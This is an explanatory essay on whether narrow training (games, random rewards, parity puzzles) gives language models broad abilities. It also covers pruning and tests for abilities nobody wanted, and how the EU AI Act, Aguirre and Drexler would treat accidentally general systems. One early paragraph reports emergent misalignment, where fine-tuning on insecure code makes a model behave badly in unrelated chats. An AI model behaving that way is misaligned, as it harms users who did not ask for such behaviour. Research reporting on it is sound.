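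On four other reasoning tests, the average score rose from 30 per cent to 51 per cent after training with rewards and to 45 per cent after training with imitation. Most of the gain came from a planning test, where the score rose from 11 per cent to 65 per cent with rewards and to 69 per cent with imitation. A jump this large after either kind of maths practice may reflect a change in how the model presents answers more than better planning. Without that test, the average rose by about 10 points with rewards and about 1 point with imitation.

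Huan and colleagues also calculate a *transferability index*, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in maths. The index can be misleading when the gain in maths is small. A copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning learned relatively little maths but had the highest index for other reasoning tests, 741.5 per cent.

Training by reward may preserve other abilities because the model learns from its own answers, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that training by reward changed the model's internal activity and word probabilities less than imitation did.

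In *emergent misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This is evidence that narrow training can have wide effects, but not that it produces general capability, because the model's behavior changes without any gain in ability.

### What carried over

If the gains came from a model of the game, a language model that learned the game better should have improved more elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models. Its win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its average on the eight reasoning tests was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0. Training against a fixed Mistral model instead gave an average of 29.6.

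Stojanovski and colleagues found that training their model on some games helped it more with algebra than with a game it hadn't practised. Its algebra score rose from 24 to 46 per cent, but it solved only 3.3 per cent of problems from the new game, up from none before training.

Snake also created little need for the model to learn a world model. The prompt stated the rules, and each answer was rewarded immediately, so the model never had to follow the consequences of a move through later turns. The theorems about goals that concern only the next step suggest that such a task requires very little knowledge of the effects of actions.

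The model seems to have carried over ways of working through a problem from poker to maths. Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to find recurring methods in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, their model worked case by case in 72 per cent of the poker games and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. This meant considering what would happen if it folded or called in poker, and trying each possible value of a number in maths. It looked for patterns in 35 per cent of the poker games and 45 per cent of the maths solutions. Calculating expected values carried over much less, at 78 per cent in poker and 28 per cent in maths, because most maths problems involve no gamble.

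The change shows in one problem, where the model had to give three ages in the history of the universe, each rounded to the nearest power of ten. Early in training, the model did not separate the three parts and got the last one wrong. By the middle of training, it handled each part separately but still rounded wrongly. By the end, it also rounded the last age correctly.

This evidence is only suggestive, because a habit can be common in both poker and maths without poker training having caused it to appear in maths. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to do the sorting, checking some of its judgements by hand, and concentrated on poker games that the model had won. But other evidence fits the idea that such habits carry over. When Liu and colleagues' model stopped writing out its reasoning, its maths score fell sharply. Huan and colleagues found that reward-based training on maths mainly changed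 the use of logical words such as "But" and "So". Wong and colleagues found that puzzles helped most with maths problems of medium difficulty, which often require several steps of elimination. Puzzles helped little with easy problems or with the hardest, which often depend on a special trick.

Some of the gains that carried over were more closely related to the content of the games. Training on Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and training on the rotation game helped most with questions about angles and lengths. The model could have learned a skill with grids and shapes, or hints in the prompts could have produced the gains. Neither explanation requires the model to predict what a snake will do. These experiments therefore support the claim that narrow training can have broad effects, but they give little support to the idea that a world model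 causes those effects.

### Rewards by coin toss

The main doubt about all these gains is that the training may have brought out abilities the models already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) greatly strengthened this doubt in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with useless or misleading rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching incorrect labels, 21.4 with random rewards, and 13.8 with rewards only for the layout of the answer.

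During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the method makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should roughly cancel out. But the method also stops pushing a word's probability once it has moved too far from its starting value. If the limit is 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. For this Qwen model, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which tended to help.

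Other researchers have disputed this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that random rewards gave two other model families little benefit or made them worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the older test, MATH-500. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning, which would mean that much of the improvement was not in maths.

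Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without this contamination. Their training questions came from sources not on the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the model is less likely to have seen them, but it could still have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that the asymmetry in the training method is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models from other families can benefit too. It concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts and training settings.

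*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a starker experiment, in which researchers trained a version of the OLMo-2 language model on strings of random word fragments and decided each reward by coin toss. When they preceded the random text with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Training on random text without the instruction had a very different result. They saw the same pattern in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

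The training contained no maths problems and no information about which answers were correct, so it cannot have taught OLMo-2 much maths. Most of the gain of up to 48 points must have come from ability the model already had but did not use reliably. The experiment is also evidence that the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

### New ability or ability brought out?

The games did more than supply random rewards. When Xie and colleagues chose the "correct" Snake moves at random, the average score barely changed. In *SPIRAL*, performance collapsed when the model played poker against an opponent that moved at random. The models needed informative rewards or a suitable opponent to improve, but that doesn't show that they gained a new ability, because an informative reward can also teach a model which of its existing methods to use.

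Xie and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The model trained on games did better than the model without that training when each had one attempt, but fell behind it when both had enough attempts.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance of solving the first but can no longer solve the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the untrained one 10 per cent. With 32 attempts at each, the untrained model has about a 97 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained one can still solve only the first.

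This test can exaggerate what the untrained model knows, because a model that guesses enough times on a multiple-choice question will get the right answer without understanding the question. Still, if the games had taught something entirely new, the trained model should have kept solving problems that the untrained one never could.

Stojanovski and colleagues do claim one case of new ability, because their model solved some game problems after training and none before. But they used only 50 test problems, so its score of 3.3 per cent means fewer than two correct answers on average. Liu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. Training on maths brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 46.0, and self-play at their three games then raised it to about 48. The games therefore added something that maths practice had not, though this too could have been a dormant ability.

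The benefit of further training also seems to depend heavily on the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size on their own algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On MATH, a standard set of maths problems, the Qwen model improved from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent and the Llama model only from 45.1 to 46.2. If the practice problems had taught most of the skill, the two models should have gained more similar amounts. The models may have differed in how much useful ability they already had, or in how easily this training could bring it out.

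It may not matter to a user whether training created an ability or brought out one the model already had, since the model answers more questions correctly either way. The difference matters more for the argument that narrow training can produce general capability by accident. A firm that trains a language model to plan van routes might also make it better at algebra, because working through cases helps with both. But a new program trained only on the firm's van logs would have no abilities from earlier training on maths, science or ordinary language for the route planning to bring out.

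## Can developers keep a system narrow, and would they notice if it were not?

For many jobs, developers can keep a system narrow by keeping its training data narrow. This fails when a narrow skill is hard to learn without broader training. A developer who trains broadly to teach that skill must then remove the other abilities the system gained, or accept a system that can do more than its job requires. Whether developers would notice the extra abilities depends on which tests they run.

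### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data alone. They used parity puzzles, in which the network receives a row of ones and zeros and has to say whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. It has to learn from examples which positions count.

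In the main experiment, each row had 64 digits and four switches, and each switch had its own hidden set of four positions. The answer depended on that switch's four positions if only one switch was on, and on all 16 positions if all four were on. A network can therefore solve the four-switch puzzle by solving the four one-switch puzzles and checking whether an odd number of them came out odd.

Without the easy puzzles, the hard one gives a learner almost no guidance, because partial progress doesn't raise the score. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than chance, since the remaining digit reverses the answer half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

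Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four easy puzzles and the hard one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the hard puzzle, most of them within 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the hard puzzle alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, although they saw far more examples of it than most of the successful networks did.

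The networks in these runs had two hidden layers, which are stages of calculation between the input and the output. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the hard puzzle from the mixture, and they took much longer. This fits the idea that an early layer solves the easy puzzles and a later one combines the answers. But the mixture also helped networks with one hidden layer, so that idea can't be the whole explanation.

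The argument for accidental generality treats broad ability as a possible by-product of a narrow task, but in this experiment the training itself was broad. A developer who cares about only one score may have to train a system on other things to raise it, and the system may end up able to do those things too. Suppose the delivery firm wants its program to predict traffic jams after football matches. Its logs cover few matches, so the firm adds train timetables, ticket sales and weather reports to the training data. The program may also learn to predict train delays, though nobody at the firm wanted that ability.

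The extra training in the experiment was only modestly broad, though, because it covered just the components of the hard puzzle. A developer who knew the components of a real skill could teach only those. Developers seldom know them, so they have reason to train on whatever is available. Michaud and colleagues think this dependence of skills on their components may partly explain why general models are so strong at many specialised jobs. They also call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

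### Removing what the job does not need

If breadth matters only during training, a developer could train a broad network and then *prune* it, which means removing parts such as individual units. Michaud and colleagues pruned their small networks by switching off each unit in turn, measuring how much the average error on the wanted skill changed, and removing the units with the smallest effect first.

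The researchers tested pruning on networks that had learned two separate families of parity puzzles, each with three easy puzzles and a hard one that combined them. They wanted to keep the ability to solve one family's hard puzzle and remove the ability to solve the other's. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with a little more training. Often, a little more training could also restore some of the unwanted skill. That training was too short to teach the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived pruning. Results varied considerably between networks, and in some of them pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

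Removing one skill from a network is hard because nothing in training requires each skill to have its own units. Suppose one unit's activity is *a* + *b* and another's is *a* − *b*, where *a* matters for the wanted skill and *b* for the unwanted one. The next layer can recover *a* by adding the two activities and *b* by subtracting one from the other. Neither unit contains *b* alone, so deleting either one damages both skills. Networks may mix skills this way because they have to represent more facts than they have units.

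Michaud and colleagues had more success when they first encouraged the network to concentrate its skills. They trained it further on the wanted puzzle and added a penalty to its error,

R = Σ √(sum of the squares of a unit's weights),

where the sum Σ runs over all the units, and a unit's weights are the adjustable numbers on its connections. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. If two units have one of these weights each, they add 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore favours using fewer units, and it shrinks connections that the wanted skill does not need. After this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily, and they could no longer restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is a form of *unlearning*, the deliberate removal of a skill from a trained network.

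The result is encouraging, but the network was tiny and the researchers knew exactly which skill they wanted to remove. A firm worried about accidental abilities would not have a list of them. The penalty partly avoids this problem because it needs examples only of the skill to be kept. In a large network, however, that skill may depend on much of what the developer hopes to remove.

### Pruning compared with copying

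A developer can also use *distillation*, which trains a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible answer. Michaud and colleagues compared this with pruning, first on images of handwritten digits. They started with a network that recognised all ten digits and wanted a small one that recognised only the even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation for a given size of network. It could also consistently produce accurate networks with fewer than 25 hidden units, which neither distillation nor training from scratch could do.

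They then tried to make a small language model that specialised in Python. They pruned a Llama model with about a billion adjustable numbers and retrained it briefly on Python files. For a given size and amount of data, it predicted Python much better than models trained from scratch or models trained to copy a Llama model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers. The researchers call this finding tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model.

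Pruning units at random worked about as well as choosing carefully which ones to prune, once the model had been trained further. The model apparently had no separate group of "Python units" for the careful method to keep.

Pruning a large model has a drawback for a developer who wants a narrow system. It is efficient because the small model inherits much of what the large one learned, but the small model may inherit unwanted abilities in the same way. Michaud and colleagues showed that their pruned language models were small and good at Python, but they did not test what the models could still do outside Python, so they did not show that the models were narrow. A network trained from scratch on only Python files is safer in this respect, though it could still learn about many other subjects from programmers' comments.

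Michaud and colleagues suggest that how well developers can make narrow versions of today's models depends on what makes those models general. If a model is a large collection of separate mechanisms for separate tasks, a developer should in principle be able to extract a few of them. If it relies on a single method for everything, a narrow version may need nearly all of it. Othello-GPT's square-by-square rules look like a collection, while the Sokoban agent's shared weights, which its designers built in, look more like a single method.

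### Looking for abilities nobody asked for

A developer can't be sure of keeping a system narrow, so it matters whether tests would reveal that it had broadened. The delivery program is hard to test for this because it outputs only routes and nobody can give it a new task.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it would miss in the delivery program |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the trained task | How well the program plans routes | Any knowledge that does not change a route |
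| Tests on unrelated tasks | Abilities that users can already reach | Any ability it has no way to receive a request for |
| Brief fine-tuning | Knowledge that a little training can turn into a new ability | Abilities that nobody thought to test, and knowledge in a form that is hard to reuse |
| Probes | Whether someone can read a chosen fact from the network's activity | Facts nobody chose, and whether the program uses the ones they find |
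| Extraction of a model from behaviour | Probabilities implied by the program's choices between goals | Most of its knowledge, because its goal never changes |

A high score on the trained task is no evidence of breadth, as AlphaZero shows. The firm would learn more by closing roads or altering traffic in a simulation. If the program kept finding good routes, it would probably have a coherent map of the city, but the test would not show what else the program could do.

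Developers usually assess language models by testing them on unrelated tasks. Good results are fairly strong evidence of breadth, but bad results are much weaker evidence of narrowness, because a poor opening can hide ability, as it did with the chess network, and so can a badly worded prompt, as with Veo 3. If the delivery program scored zero in algebra, that would show only that it has no way to receive an algebra question.

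Brief fine-tuning avoids this problem by giving the program a way to respond. Suppose the firm replaces the program's route output with one that chooses where ambulances should wait, and trains it on 500 past emergencies. It also trains an untrained network of the same design on the same 500 cases. If the converted program gets ambulances to patients within eight minutes 80 per cent of the time and the new network manages 60 per cent, the difference comes from what the program learned while delivering parcels. If the new network needs 5,000 cases to catch up, the earlier learning substituted for about 4,500 training cases.

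One such result would show only that ambulances and parcels use the same roads. The firm would have to repeat the comparison on tasks increasingly unlike delivery, such as forecasting electricity demand or sorting insurance claims. If the advantage disappears after the first few, the program is still narrow. The firm could also run the same tests on copies saved at intervals during training to see whether the program was getting broader.

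The fine-tuning has to be short, because with enough training a network can learn the new task from the test itself. Michaud and colleagues chose a length at which a network could not have learned the puzzle from scratch, and any developer could set a limit the same way by first training a fresh network. The coin-toss experiment with OLMo-2 shows how much ability training can expose without teaching it.

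Failure to find an advantage from fine-tuning is again harder to interpret than success, because the same fine-tuning may bring out less of what one model knows than of what another knows. This may be one reason Llama gained less than Qwen. A developer who found no advantage would have some evidence, but not proof, that the program was narrow.

Probes work even if a system has no way to receive a task or express an answer. If the firm suspected that its program was learning about households, it could use a probe to look for the hours when people are at home or the ages of their children. It would have to check that a similar probe could not find the same facts in the raw delivery records. A positive result would give the firm warning before anyone built an output that could use this knowledge. However, a probe needs examples with known answers and a well-chosen question, as the early probes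 of Othello-GPT showed.

The algorithm that recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices needs an agent that accepts many different goals. The firm could approximate the algorithm by varying the program's surroundings instead of its goal, as in the earlier example of the lane closure. This would recover some of what the program had learned about traffic, but only things that sometimes affect its journey times.

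For a system like this one, I would rely most on brief fine-tuning, with probes to suggest which tasks to try. The important question is how little work it would take to repurpose the system, and fine-tuning comes closest to answering it.

### How the European Union defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they made the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 3(63) defines such a model mainly by its abilities. It must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

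The definition doesn't list tasks or set a pass mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers an indicative criterion that is easier to check. A model should count as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission emphasizes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

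The threshold of 10²³ operations is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion adjustable numbers on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number for each fragment of text, so a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

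When the EU's AI Office consulted on draft guidelines, it considered benchmarks and similar tools, which test ability directly, "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final guidelines leave open using benchmarks in future. The draft also had a lower threshold, 10²² operations. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of models below 10²³ were unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research.

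The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that does not meet it can still be general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough. The Commission gives several examples of models that took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, and still do not count:

- A model for chess or video games, or for weather or other physical systems, does not produce the listed kinds of output. Its narrow abilities confirm that it is outside the definition.
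- A model that turns speech into text, or text into speech, does generate language, but it falls outside the definition if it can do only that job competently.
- A model that makes music from written prompts can produce sung words, and one that makes sound effects may produce poor-quality speech. Neither is general-purpose if its competence goes no further.

In all these examples, the Commission assumes that somebody already knows how narrow the model's abilities are. The guidelines state what would follow if a model trained "specifically" for chess could only play chess, but they leave it to a case-by-case assessment to determine whether it can do anything else.

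The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ a year later, in July 2026. It also covers the amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, which mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems, and notes that the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

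A general-purpose model above a higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it and report serious incidents. The European Commission says this threshold is under review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

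According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, but the experiments with games and coin tosses show that even a small amount of fine-tuning can change what a model does across many subjects. The FAQ also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, so a delivery firm would not be exempt just because it kept its dispatching program to itself.

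### Stopping general systems and allowing tools

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much stronger rule, that governments should prevent the development of smarter-than-human AGI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In a full AGI, each would match or exceed the best human performance. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three.

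Aguirre's plan has four parts. Developers would have to measure and report the compute they use. Governments would set hard limits on the compute used for training models and for running them, and enforce those limits by law and through security features in specialised chips. A developer whose system combined autonomy, generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for harm the system caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. More limited and controllable systems could qualify for protection from that liability. Finally, the most capable and dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built or released them, while specialised ones would get lighter oversight.

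The plan therefore uses both compute and ability. The limits on compute have the advantage of applying whatever the developer intended, and whether or not anyone notices that a system has become general. But they apply equally to a general system and a weather model of the same size, so the other parts of the plan have to distinguish between the two.

Aguirre describes narrow AI as limited in scope, deliberately trained for one or a few tasks, and in need of retraining for new ones. A chess program fits all of these descriptions. An accidentally general system would not, because its developer would have trained it for one task but its scope would be wide. Such a system would still qualify for protection from liability if regulators based that protection on the system's original purpose. Basing it on tested scope would give the developer a strong reason to run the tests.

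Generality alone would not put a system on the forbidden side of Aguirre's line. The dispatching program already acts with little supervision and may plan routes better than any person, so it has some autonomy and a narrow form of intelligence. It lacks only generality, so unexpectedly becoming general could put it over the line. A model that answers questions only when asked might be further from the line, even though it is more general than the dispatching program.

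### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that nobody should need to cross such a line, because a large collection of AI services could supply the capabilities people expect from a general system. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third plan deliveries. The collection would also include services that develop new services. General intelligence would belong to the whole collection rather than to a single agent. Michaud and colleagues cite Drexler in suggesting that an ecosystem of narrow tools might reduce the risk of people losing control, since a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world.

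In this model, the main way to judge a system is by its intended use, since a service is a bounded job that someone wants done. Its weak point is the assumption that a bounded job leads to a bounded system. The parity experiment suggests that developers may sometimes need broad training to produce a good service. They could train broadly and then deliver only a small part of the resulting system, but the pruning experiments do not yet show that they can reliably remove the rest. Cost is another difficulty, since one general system can be cheaper than many specialized systems whose jobs overlap.

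The model also makes generality harder to detect when systems are tested individually. A thousand services could each appear narrow, while a program that passed work between them could complete almost any task. Aguirre accepts that people will combine tools into sophisticated systems, and wants human oversight to remain when they do. To check this, a regulator would have to test the whole arrangement, including whatever selects the next service.

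### Which rule would catch an accident?

Intended use is the wrong test for accidental generality, which the developer by definition did not intend. It is still useful for other purposes, such as deciding which systems are high-risk under the AI Act. Mayer Brown explains that under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determine what a system is for. The guidance interprets the management of workers broadly enough to include allocating work, so a program that assigns rounds to drivers might be high-risk even though it is completely narrow.

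A compute threshold would catch an accidentally general system only if its training was large enough. Suppose a firm records the position of each of its 1,000 vans every second, ten hours a day, 300 days a year. It would collect about 11 billion records annually. A network with a billion adjustable numbers that used each record once, at six operations per number, would need about 1,500 years of these records to reach the threshold of 10²³ operations. Simulated traffic could supply far more practice, as games against itself did for AlphaZero, so a firm could pass the threshold if it wanted to. Even then, the Commission's criterion would indicate that the program was not general-purpose, because it would produce routes and not language.

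Only a test of ability would reveal the mistake. Under the Act's definition, a model that fails the criterion can still qualify as general-purpose through its abilities. But the provider or the Commission would first have to look for those abilities, and the duty to evaluate a model falls on providers whose models are already classed as general-purpose with systemic risk. The definition also leaves open whether a model is "capable" of a task that it can perform only after an hour of fine-tuning. The answer could determine whether the law treats the dispatching program as general.

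A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the models' abilities to decide which ones count as general. Developers would briefly fine-tune every model above the compute threshold, whatever its output, on a fixed set of unrelated tasks, and do the same with an untrained network of the same design for comparison. A chess program would presumably gain little from its earlier training and remain outside the rules. The tests would cost little compared with training a very large model, but a threshold low enough to include a program trained on one firm's van logs would also include a huge number of ordinary systems that nobody has reason to suspect of being general.
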